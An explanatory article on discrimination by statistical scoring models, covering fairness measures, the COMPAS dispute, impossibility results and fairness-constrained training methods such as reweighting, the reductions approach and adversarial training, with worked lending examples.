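# Remedies for discriminatory models: fairness constraints, audits and inclusive training data

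## How is discrimination by a model measured, and why do the measures conflict?

Banks, employers, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use statistical models to score people. A model takes information about a person, such as income, past debts or previous arrests, and returns a number, usually an estimate of the probability that the person will repay a loan, do well in a job, fall ill or commit another crime. The organisation then picks a threshold and treats people who score above it differently from those below. Developers fit the model to past cases with known outcomes, so it reproduces the patterns in those cases.

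A model can treat groups unequally without anyone intending it. *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026) defines the problem broadly as prejudicial, unjust, inaccurate or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes based on race, gender or other attributes. Anti-discrimination law forbids discrimination only on certain characteristics, such as race, sex and age, which lawyers call protected attributes.

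People who want to repair discriminatory models mostly propose three remedies. A fairness constraint changes the model or its outputs to limit a measured gap between groups, while otherwise keeping the model as accurate as possible. An audit measures how the model behaves. More inclusive training data changes the cases from which the model learns. All three remedies need a measure of unequal treatment, and the available measures often conflict.

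### Where disparities come from

Disparities have four main sources, and several can be at work in one model.

A developer may have too little data on a group. A lender with 50,000 past loans to one group and 500 to another will get a model that fits the large group but does little better than guess about the small one. Members of the small group may also show their reliability in different ways, such as steady rent payments instead of a long credit history. Having little data also makes the resulting harm hard to measure. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that the usual measures often flag gaps that are only noise in small subgroups, while fixed cut-offs miss real gaps in large ones.

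The label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, may be wrong. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their records show only whom the police arrested. If officers arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the records overstate that group's offending. An error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups is called label bias. A label can also be accurate but badly chosen. A hospital that wants to find the sickest patients but trains its model to predict future spending will overlook people who are ill but have poor access to care.

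Other features can stand in for a protected attribute. In a segregated city, a postcode reveals a lot about race, so deleting race from the data achieves little. Ferrara describes a credit model that refuses creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect historical redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there. Such effects can also be hard to detect, because a model may favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, so that the totals match even though the model reaches its decisions differently for each group.

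Finally, the groups may differ in their base rates, meaning the share of each group that truly has the outcome. An accurate model will reproduce that difference, even if past injustice caused it. Nobody can tell a real difference in base rates from label bias using the records alone, because both appear as a gap in the recorded outcome. Much of the disagreement over particular models is about which of the two explains the gap.

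### Measuring the gap between groups

A made-up lender shows how the measures work. It has 1,000 applicants from group A, of whom 600 would repay, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 400 would repay. In group A, its model approves 480 people who would repay and 80 who would default. In group B, it approves 280 who would repay and 60 who would default. A "positive" here is an approval. A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, which is one reason measurement is harder in practice.

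| Measure | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | repayers ÷ applicants | 60% | 40% |
| Selection rate | approvals ÷ applicants | 560 ÷ 1,000 = 56% | 340 ÷ 1,000 = 34% |
| True positive rate | approved repayers ÷ repayers | 480 ÷ 600 = 80% | 280 ÷ 400 = 70% |
| False positive rate | approved defaulters ÷ defaulters | 80 ÷ 400 = 20% | 60 ÷ 600 = 10% |
| Precision | approved repayers ÷ approvals | 480 ÷ 560 = 85.7% | 280 ÷ 340 = 82.4% |
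| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ applicants | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80% | 820 ÷ 1,000 = 82% |

Demographic parity means equal selection rates. The lender is far from it, with an impact ratio for group B (its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group) of 34 ÷ 56 = 0.61. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice, an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. The course notes in Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* trace the rule to federal guidelines of 1978. The guidelines generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but a smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers and could be due to chance. Below, "adverse impact" has a narrower meaning: an impact ratio under 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. The lender meets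 both conditions, since a difference of 22 points between two groups of 1,000 is far larger than chance would produce.

Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. The lender fails this test too. It refuses 30% of group B applicants who would repay, against 20% in group A, and it approves applicants who would default twice as often in group A as in group B. Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement that only the true positive rates be equal.

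Precision, however, is almost the same in both groups, so the lender can rely on an approval about equally in either group. Overall accuracy is 81% (1,620 correct decisions out of 2,000) and is slightly higher in group B than in group A. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model serves group B better.

The scores behind a model's decisions are calibrated when people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. Calibration is closely related to equal precision, but Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that one can hold without the other. Precision averages over everyone above the threshold. If group A's approved applicants mostly score 0.95 and group B's mostly score 0.75, precision will be higher in group A even when the score is calibrated.

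### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between these measures drew public attention in 2016. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, and Broward County in Florida used it mainly in deciding whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* linked the scores of 7,214 defendants to arrest records for the following two years and treated every medium or high score as a positive, which here is the unfavorable result for the defendant.

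Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, against 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 47.7% of white defendants had a low score, against 28.0% of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that a medium or high score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. ProPublica's tables support this, showing a precision of 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, and Chouldechova confirmed that the scores were roughly calibrated.

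The data contained a mistake, but it does not settle the dispute. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had dropped non-reoffenders whom they could not follow for two years but kept reoffenders whom they could not follow for that long. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the sample and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the precision but barely changes the false negative rate. The false positive rate stays the same because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

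So both sides were reading the table correctly. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers in educational and employment testing met the same difficulty in the 1960s and 1970s, when they proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that a test could not satisfy them all at once. The COMPAS dispute prompted computer scientists to work out exactly when the conflict arises.

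### The impossibility results

Chouldechova derived the conflict from a piece of bookkeeping. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The model produces p × N × TPR true positives and (1 − p) × N × FPR false positives, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Among the people marked positive, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − precision) ÷ precision. Setting this equal to the ratio of the two counts and solving for the false positive rate gives

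FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR.

For group A this comes to 1.5 × (80/480) × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B to 0.667 × (60/280) × 0.7 = 0.1, as in the table. The identity holds for any model at any threshold. If two groups have different base rates, the first factor differs between them, so at least one of the other quantities must differ too.

Suppose the lender now gives group B the same error rates as group A, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, for example by setting a separate threshold for each group. It then approves 320 of group B's 400 repayers and 120 of its 600 defaulters. Precision in group B drops to 320 ÷ 440 = 72.7%, against 85.7% in group A, so more than a quarter of the loans to group B go bad. The lender could instead hold group B to group A's precision and true positive rate, but by the identity, group B's false positive rate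 would then have to fall to 8.9%, less than half of group A's.

In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. At those rates, a model with equal precision and equal true positive rates for both groups would still have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9.

When base rates differ between groups and a model produces any false positives, it cannot have equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and equal precision across the groups. A model whose only errors are false negatives can meet all three conditions. For example, a lender that never approved a defaulter would have a precision of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, and it could also have equal true positive rates, even if it refused many good applicants.

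Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for scores. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't have it. All three can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

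The lender example can be used to prove this. If 100 people have a calibrated score of 0.7, then 70 of them repay, and their scores also add up to 70. Over a whole group, therefore, the scores add up to the number of repayers. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y that of repayers, and assume that both are the same in the two groups. Group A, where 60% repay, gives the equation 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6, and group B, where 40% repay, gives 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means that every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, and imperfect scores can satisfy them. The proof holds however the scores were produced, so it applies to human experts as much as to software.

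Demographic parity conflicts with the other measures for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Once the lender has given both groups a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, it approves 56% of group A and 44% of group B. The impact ratio has risen to 0.79, slightly below the four-fifths threshold. The 12-point gap in approval rates equals the base-rate gap (20 points) multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates (0.6). With these base rates, the gap disappears only if the true and false positive rates are equal, which would make the lender's decisions no better than random. A calibrated score also cannot have the same distribution in both groups, because its average in each group equals that group's base rate.

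Smola and Smola turn this into a lower limit on unfairness. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps must be at least the base-rate gap times the difference between the true and false positive rates. For the lender, the limit is 12 points. The original model's gaps add up to 32 points (22 in selection and 10 in error rates), so unequal base rates alone do not make the whole total unavoidable.

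### Small gaps are often possible

The theorems concern exact equality, which few organisations need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined what happens if the measures may differ by a few points between groups. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the arithmetically possible combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision in two groups. Across all the base rates they tried, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many possible combinations as long as the two base rates were within 20 points of each other, and the most when both were near 50%.

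The lender is exactly at that limit. Suppose a better model approved 480 repayers and 60 defaulters in group A, and 320 repayers and 60 defaulters in group B. The true positive rates would both be 80%, the false positive rates 15% and 10%, and the precision 88.9% and 84.2%. No gap exceeds 5 points. But this model is right in 84% of cases, compared with 81% for the original, and the lender cannot work out from the arithmetic how to obtain such a model.

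Bell and colleagues searched 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets for sets of people a model could select with small gaps on all three measures and no loss of precision. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where 20.9% of women and 24.2% of men default, such sets existed whatever share of people the model selected. For diabetes in a Bangladeshi hospital, where 90.1% of women and 44.8% of men were affected, they existed only when the model selected between 5% and 10% of patients. They found none for one Ukrainian school examination. The same reservation applies here, because the search used the true outcomes, which no model has in advance. The results show that small gaps on all three measures can be mathematically possible without a loss of precision, but a developer still has to find out whether the available data allow a model to achieve them.

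None of this contradicts Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved an approximate version of their theorem. As the tolerated gaps shrink towards zero, either the base rates must approach equality or the predictions must approach perfection. A tolerance of 5 points is far from zero when base rates differ by 10 or 15 points.

### When people respond to the model

The impossibility results take base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026) drop that assumption in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* and show that the conflict between equal error rates and equal precision can then disappear.

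In this model, each person chooses whether to comply with a requirement, such as filing an honest tax return, at a private cost that varies from person to person. A decision-maker then uses a noisy signal of that behaviour to make a favourable decision (no audit) or an unfavourable one (an audit). The stakes are the difference in value between the two. Suppose that avoiding an audit is worth 1,000 dollars, and that honesty raises the chance of avoiding one from 20% to 80%. Honesty is then worth 600 dollars, so everyone who can comply for less than that does. The base rate, which is the share of people who comply, therefore depends on both the error rates and the stakes.

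The institution first randomises some of its decisions so that both groups have the same true and false positive rates. It then adjusts the stakes for each group until both comply at the same rate. Because base rates and error rates are now equal, precision is equal too. Equal base rates are one of the exceptions in the original theorems, and Penn and Patty reach this exception by changing how people behave.

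Closing the gap in compliance between groups may require the same decision to have different consequences, or stakes, for each group. In one worked example, compliance costs are higher throughout group Y than in group X. Without incentives, 50% of X and 16% of Y would comply, and equal stakes can never close the gap. The institution has to offer Y larger stakes to raise its compliance to 50%. In another example, costs in X are more spread out, and large equal stakes bring both groups to 84%. In a third, equal stakes work only if the institution penalises compliance, which lowers the groups from 50% and 84% to 16%. Penn and Patty show that equal stakes, incentives that do not penalise compliance, equal error rates and equal precision are attainable together only if the two groups have the same share of people with costs below some level that is zero or higher.

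This approach helps only if people know how the institution will judge them and can change the behaviour in question, and if the institution knows enough about each group's costs to set the stakes. These conditions may hold for tax compliance or eligibility for benefits. Penn and Patty acknowledge that they do not hold for a diagnosis or a criminal record, so the approach would not have settled the dispute over COMPAS. In the model, a bigger reward and a harsher penalty are also interchangeable ways to raise the stakes, but a disadvantaged group would be unlikely to consider a harsher penalty fair.

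### Choosing a measure

Because the measures conflict, someone has to choose among them. The choice depends on who bears each kind of mistake and how much the chooser trusts the recorded outcomes, so it cannot be made on mathematical grounds alone.

Demographic parity makes most sense when the main concern is access itself. Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment and admissions, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. People tend to overlook that it does not use the label, the recorded outcome. Equalised odds, precision and calibration all compare the model with that outcome, so if the record is biased, a model can score well on them by reproducing the bias. The objection to demographic parity is that it ignores real differences between groups. To reach it, the lender would have to refuse more people in group A who would repay or lend to more people in group B who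 will default, and a loan that someone cannot repay harms the borrower.

The argument for equal error rates focuses on the people a model wrongly flags. ProPublica replied to Northpointe that COMPAS might look unbiased to the judges who used it but very different to defendants whom it had wrongly marked as future criminals. Chouldechova quantified the harm with a hypothetical sentencing policy that gives the maximum penalty to everyone marked high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. For a defendant who would not reoffend, the expected extra penalty from belonging to the group with the higher false positive rate is the gap in those rates times the difference between the two penalties. If the penalties were a year apart, the COMPAS gap of 21 points would give Black defendants who were not going to reoffend sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than those of white defendants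 like them. Critics of this measure answer that error rates depend on a group's make-up as well as on how the model treats its members. The model will make more mistakes about a group with many members near the threshold, even if it applies the same rule to everyone.

People who act on scores tend to want calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if a score of 0.7 means a 70% risk in one group and 50% in another, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. But calibration alone offers little protection against discrimination. A lender could give every resident of a district the district's average repayment rate. If the groups repay at the same rate within each district, these scores would be calibrated, yet the lender would reject every reliable borrower in a poor district.

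*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) defends another measure, the ratio of false positives to false negatives. Hellman argues that a difference in this ratio between groups does not amount to unfairness but gives good reason to suspect it. The COMPAS tables show why one might agree. Among Black defendants, 151 people were wrongly marked as a risk for every 100 reoffenders who received a low score. Among white defendants the figure was 76, so false positives were the more common error for Black defendants and false negatives for white defendants.

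The setting often decides which of these arguments has most weight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends equal false negative rates for a screening test that only leads to a second look; equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive is a person held without cause; and calibration for a clinical score that a physician reads against one threshold. This is sensible advice, but a real case can fit two of these descriptions, as Amsterdam found when it had to pick a measure for a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. Whichever measure is chosen, reporting it alone hides any losses on the others. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) makes this criticism of studies that test a fairness method on a single measure.

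An organisation also cannot avoid choosing between measures by adopting every one it can find and tolerating small gaps in each. Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist certifies that a model is fair, even when base rates are equal. Each item on the list compares some average between the two groups, and if the groups' data differ in any way, some average that is not on the list differs too. That remaining difference may not matter to anyone, but the value of passing a checklist depends on the reasons for choosing the measures on it.

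Some complaints fall outside all these comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes the complaint that a person fares worse than others from the complaint that a person does not get the treatment they are due. For example, a defendant may object to being detained because of a statistical forecast at all, and equal error rates across groups would not answer that objection.

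### Fairness to individuals

Every measure so far compares groups, and a model can satisfy one of them while treating individuals arbitrarily. The lender, for example, could equalise its selection rates by approving group B applicants at random. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012, rules this out by requiring that similar people receive similar predictions. But someone must first define "similar" for the task, and that definition largely determines whether the model counts as fair. They must decide, for instance, whether two applicants with equal incomes are alike if they live in districts with very different histories of lending. Under counterfactual fairness, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that follows from membership changed accordingly. Changing the entry for race on a form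 is not enough, because a different race might also have meant a different school, district or credit history. A developer therefore needs a causal model of how group membership affects people's lives, and the data cannot fully confirm such a model. Group measures require much less, since anyone with a record of each person's group, decision and outcome can compute them by counting.

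## How do fairness constraints work during training?

Fitting a model is a search. An algorithm looks through the models of some type, such as all weighted sums of an applicant's features, for the one that makes the fewest mistakes on past cases. A fairness constraint narrows the search to models whose gap between groups stays within a limit:

minimise err(h) subject to |gap(h)| ≤ ε.

Here h is a model, err(h) is its error rate, gap(h) is whichever measure the developer chose, and ε is the tolerance. Suppose the lender chooses demographic parity and a tolerance of 5 points. This excludes the original model, whose selection rates differ by 22 points, and the search should return the most accurate remaining model. The hiring vendor pymetrics constrained its screening models in a similar way.

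The problem is hard to solve with most training algorithms. They change the model's parameters a little, check which direction reduces the error, and take a step that way, but selection rates give them no direction to follow. If the lender raises the weight on income very slightly, usually no applicant crosses the threshold and the gap stays the same. The gap jumps when an applicant does cross, so it is a step function of the parameters.

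Error rates also change in steps as a model's parameters are adjusted, so developers replace them with a smooth loss that penalises a confident mistake more than a narrow one. The gap between groups' selection rates is harder to handle. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, point out that the ratio of selection rates is also non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a model that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. The main training methods differ in how they deal with these two difficulties.

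### Reweighting the examples

The simplest method leaves the training algorithm alone and changes how much each example counts. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give a person in group s with outcome y the weight

W(s, y) = P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y).

The numerator is how common that combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In an example with ten job applicants, employers hired four of the five men and two of the five women.

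| Applicants | Number | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 2 | 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 | 3 |
| Women rejected | 3 | 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.3 = 0.67 | 2 |
| Men hired | 4 | 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 | 3 |
| Men rejected | 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 2 | 2 |

In the weighted data, 60% of each sex got the job, so inferring an applicant's sex from other features does less to improve a model's predictions. Kamiran and Calders also tried changing the recorded outcomes of borderline cases. In this example, changing one woman's outcome and one man's would equalise the hiring rates.

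Reweighting balances the data but does not check the model's decisions, so the model can still select groups at different rates if their qualifications or work histories differ. It has no tolerance setting that the developer could adjust to reduce that gap.

### Smooth stand-ins and penalties

Zafar and colleagues replace the gap with a quantity that changes smoothly. Let z be 1 for members of one group and 0 for the other, and let d(x) be an applicant's distance from the decision boundary, positive on the approval side and negative on the refusal side. Their constraint limits the covariance between the two:

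|(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ)| ≤ c.

For linear models this constraint is convex, so an algorithm can reliably find the best solution. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) describes a version for equalised odds that computes the covariance only over people the model misclassifies.

With two groups, the covariance is proportional to the difference between their average distances from the boundary. Equal averages do not guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose nine out of ten applicants in one group score +1 and the tenth scores −9, while in the other group half score +1 and half score −1. Both averages are zero, but the model approves 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. Zafar and colleagues found that selection rates became more equal as covariance fell on census and bank-marketing data, but they acknowledge that they did not prove this link.

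The problem can also be reversed, so that training minimises the covariance while allowing the training loss to rise by at most a set percentage. This version suits an organisation that can accept only a limited loss of accuracy and wants the smallest gap possible within that limit.

A penalty is a looser alternative to a constraint. The developer minimises loss + λ × gap, where λ sets the weight given to the gap. In convex problems, each limit on the gap corresponds to some value of λ, but the developer has to find that value by trial and error.

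Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained small neural networks to predict which of 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000, and limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. They ran each algorithm ten times. The table gives average results for the unconstrained model, the penalty and two of the four constrained algorithms, tested on people left out of the training data. Each gap is the groups' average distance from their mean, so smaller is better.

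| Training method | Error rate | Selection-rate gap | Error-rate gap | Predictive-value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 20.9% | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.061 |
| Penalty | 21.1% | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.056 |
| Constraint, smoothed Lagrangian | 22.3% | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.046 |
| Constraint, plain Lagrangian | 24.4% | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.221 |

Kliachkin and colleagues consider the two Lagrangian algorithms the best compromise. The smoothed one cut the error-rate gap by about 30% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The plain one cut the selection-rate gap most, but its gap in predictive values (precision, and the equivalent for people marked negative) was 0.057 on the training data and 0.221 on new people. In a second experiment, with marital status as the protected attribute, the penalty did about as well as the constraints, but only after preliminary runs to tune λ, and the results were sensitive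 to its value. The constrained algorithms were easier to control, but no such algorithm yet has a guarantee for neural networks.

### The reductions method

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that constrains the actual rates instead of a stand-in. The method needs only an ordinary training algorithm that accepts weighted examples. It runs that algorithm many times, changing the weights after each run according to the gap it measures.

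For demographic parity, the method uses two constraints per group, an upper and a lower limit, to keep the group's selection rate within ε of the overall rate. Two groups' rates can therefore differ by up to 2ε, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes of the version in the AIF360 software toolkit. For equalised odds, the method applies the same kind of constraints separately to people who have the outcome and people who do not. It cannot handle equal precision or calibration, because those measures average over sets of people defined by the model's own predictions.

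The next step is to turn the constraints into prices. Let gₖ(Q) be the amount by which a model Q departs from equality on constraint k, and let λₖ ≥ 0 be the price of that constraint. The Lagrangian adds the error rate to the charges:

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σₖ λₖ (gₖ(Q) − ε).

Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game between two algorithms. One chooses a model to minimize L, and the other chooses penalty weights for the constraints to maximize L, with the total weight capped at B. If the model breaks a constraint, the second algorithm puts all of B on the worst violation. If the model satisfies every constraint, the best weights are zero. The first algorithm therefore does best by choosing the most accurate model that satisfies the constraints, apart from a small violation that shrinks as B grows.

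The game runs in rounds:

1. The price-setter keeps a running total θₖ for each constraint, starting at zero, and sets λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)).
2. The learner trains the best model for those prices.
3. The price-setter measures that model's gaps and adds η × (gₖ − ε) to each θₖ, where η is a step size.

This is the exponentiated-gradient update. Because the totals appear in an exponent, the penalty for violating a constraint grows quickly if the models keep violating it and shrinks if they satisfy it.

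Suppose the lender sets B = 1, η = 5 and ε = 0.01. The four constraint weights all start at 0.2 and cancel out, so the first model is the ordinary one, which approves 56% of group A, 34% of group B and 45% overall. Group A's rate is 11 points above the overall rate and group B's is 11 points below it. The totals for the two constraints these gaps violate rise to 5 × (0.11 − 0.01) = 0.5, and the totals for the two opposite constraints fall to 5 × (−0.11 − 0.01) = −0.6. The new weights are 0.306 for each violated constraint and 0.102 for each opposite one. Dividing the difference by each group's share of the applicants, one half, gives a penalty of 0.41 for approving someone in group A and a reward of 0.41 for approving someone in group B. The penalty for a wrong decision is still 1.

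| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Cheaper decision | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 0.41 | 1 | approve | 0.59 |
| A, would default | 1.41 | 0 | refuse | 1.41 |
| B, would repay | −0.41 | 1 | approve | 1.41 |
| B, would default | 0.59 | 0 | refuse | 0.59 |

This is now an ordinary classification problem, with the lower-cost decision as the label and the difference between the two costs as the weight. In this round the result resembles Kamiran and Calders's reweighting, but the weights keep changing until the decisions themselves meet the limit. If the discount grew beyond 1, approving a group B applicant who would default would have the lower cost, and the method would in effect change that person's label.

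The rounds stop when neither side could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice. The final model is a random mixture of all the models trained in those rounds. For each applicant, the lender draws one of them and uses its decision. Mixing helps because single models may overshoot the target. If one model favours group A by 6 points and another favours group B by 2, using the first for a quarter of applicants and the second for the rest gives a gap of zero. However, two identical applicants can get different decisions. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries a grid of penalties and returns a single model, but the grid becomes impractical with more than a few groups. For example, equalised odds with four groups would need a search in six dimensions.

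The guarantee is that, with high probability, the mixture's true error rate is close to the lowest that any mixture meeting the constraints can achieve, and its true gaps exceed the tolerance at most slightly. For most types of model, the excess error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, and the excess gaps in inverse proportion to the square root of the number in each group. The guarantee assumes that the learner finds the best model in each round, which nobody can ensure for a neural network.

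In tests on four datasets, covering income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations, the exponentiated gradient method matched or beat the alternatives, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighting often left a substantial gap between groups. Adjusting a finished model removed the gap but sometimes reduced accuracy more. Later work, such as *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026), extends the method from yes-or-no decisions to tasks with several possible outcomes.

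### Adversarial training

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) measures unfairness with a second model, the adversary, which learns to predict a person's group from the first model's output. If the adversary can do no better than guess, the output carries no information about the group and demographic parity holds. For equalised odds, the adversary also sees the true outcome, so the output helps it only if it contains information about the group that the true outcome does not.

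The two models train together. Write p for the gradient of the main model's prediction loss and a for the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the main model's parameters. The main model steps against

p − proj(p onto a) − αa.

The first term improves the predictions. The second removes the part of the first that would affect the adversary's loss, so that the predictions do not improve by revealing the group. The third makes the adversary's task harder, and α controls how strongly this term acts.

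On a census dataset where the task is to identify people earning more than 50,000 dollars, a fairness constraint made the error rates of the two sexes almost equal, while accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The false positive rate rose from 2.5% to 6.5% for women and fell from 9.2% to 7.0% for men. The share of high earners whom the model missed rose from 36.7% to 43.5% for men but barely changed for women (44.9% to 44.6%). The constrained model was therefore not noticeably better at recognising high-earning women. It marked 195 more women as high earners, but 193 of them were not.

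In theory the method reaches exact equality if both models converge and the adversary is strong enough, but in practice it is unstable. Zhang and colleagues describe it as hard to get right, and their early models ended up nearer to demographic parity than to the equalised odds they wanted until they raised α gradually during training. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports similar instability on the same dataset. Adversarial training left a selection-rate gap of 16.3 points, with a standard deviation of 7.5, while a simple penalty on demographic parity cut the gap to 1.3. That penalty still left an error-rate gap of 20.2 points, compared with 2.4 for the new penalty that the paper proposes. The other methods may have been tuned less carefully than the paper's own, but the large standard deviation is consistent with the instability Zhang and colleagues found.

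### Helping the worst-off group

Minimax methods drop the aim of equality and minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

minimise over h the largest of loss₁(h), loss₂(h), …

Group distributionally robust optimisation does this with a rule much like the price-setter's. After each step, it multiplies every group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss) and rescales the weights to sum to one, so the group with the highest loss gains influence.

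The choice of goal matters when one group can improve more than the other. Suppose one model is wrong about 20% of people in both groups, and another is wrong about 15% of group A and 19% of group B. A constraint that allows error rates to differ by at most 2 points rules out the second model, even though it is more accurate for both groups. A minimax method picks the second model because its highest group error rate is 19% rather than 20%.

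Minimax methods can work badly when one group's outcomes are harder to predict, for example because its members have irregular incomes. That group stays the worst off whatever the algorithm does, and the method will raise group A's error from 10% to 25% if that lowers group B's from 30% to 29.9%. Minimax methods also don't constrain selection rates, so a lender with an adverse-impact problem may still have one afterwards.

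### Where a constraint stops holding

A constraint applies to the training sample, where a small group's rates are uncertain. For the lender with 50,000 past loans to one group and 500 to another, the sampling error is about ten times as large in the small group. If 200 of its 500 borrowers repaid, a true positive rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so keeping the measured gap within 1 point doesn't ensure that the true gap is that small. Zafar and colleagues had this problem with a racial category that made up 0.8% of their data and never reached parity. In Kliachkin and colleagues' second experiment, the penalised model met every limit in training but eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on new data. *FIFA* (2022) offers a modified loss for such unbalanced data, and the developer can combine this loss with the reductions method.

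More data does not help if the population changes. Suppose a model approves 60% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones in group B. If the training data contain equal numbers of each, the group's selection rate is 40%, the same as in group A. In a new town where 80% of group B applicants are self-employed, the same model selects 28% of the group. If group A's rate stays at 40%, the impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.7.

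A constraint also covers only the groups that the developer names. If a lender approves 50% of white women and Black men but 30% of white men and Black women, and the four groups are equally large, approval rates are equal by sex and by race, even though Black women are approved less often than Black men. If the developer names every combination of traits, some groups soon have too few records. Kliachkin and colleagues' software can define up to 5.7 billion subgroups in US census records.

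All these methods need each person's protected attribute during training, but most do not need it afterwards, since the finished model can make predictions from the other features alone. This is their main practical advantage over methods that set a separate threshold for each group. But an organisation that has never recorded its applicants' race cannot use these training methods directly, and Agarwal and colleagues left that case as an open problem.

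Finally, training fixes the tolerance, so an organisation that later wants a stricter limit generally has to retrain the model, as Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) point out in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*. Their method trains a model's internal features so that later threshold changes reduce accuracy less. They report results comparable to those of constrained training, without the retraining.

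### Which method works best?

Published comparisons of fairness methods reach different results, and much of the difference comes from how researchers set up the tests. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) built a benchmark, *ABCFair*, to show this. They ran ten methods on six datasets. Four of the methods change the data, five change the training and one sets thresholds after training. They varied the fairness measure, how groups were defined, and whether the output was a score or a yes-or-no decision, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

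Defrance and colleagues found that merely switching from scores to yes-or-no decisions changed how the methods ranked. One task was to predict which of 1.1 million people in US census data have public health insurance. They first judged the scores by how often a randomly chosen person with this insurance scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. The unconstrained model reached 81.2%. With a limit on the gap in average scores between two groups, several penalty methods matched that figure, while the threshold method reached only about 70%. On yes-or-no decisions, the threshold method reached 78.8% accuracy, the same as the unconstrained model. The reductions method did poorly on both measures, with about 70% on scores and 72.3% on decisions, despite its good results in Agarwal and colleagues' own tests.

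The size of the gap depended on how groups were defined. For the unconstrained model in the benchmark, the group furthest from the overall average score differed from it by 4.6% with two groups, by 17% with groups based on several attributes one at a time, and by 48% with groups based on combinations of those attributes. Methods that change the data had trouble meeting the strictest limits. Some methods that change the training also narrowed gaps they did not target. By contrast, a demographic-parity penalty in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* left a 20-point gap in error rates.

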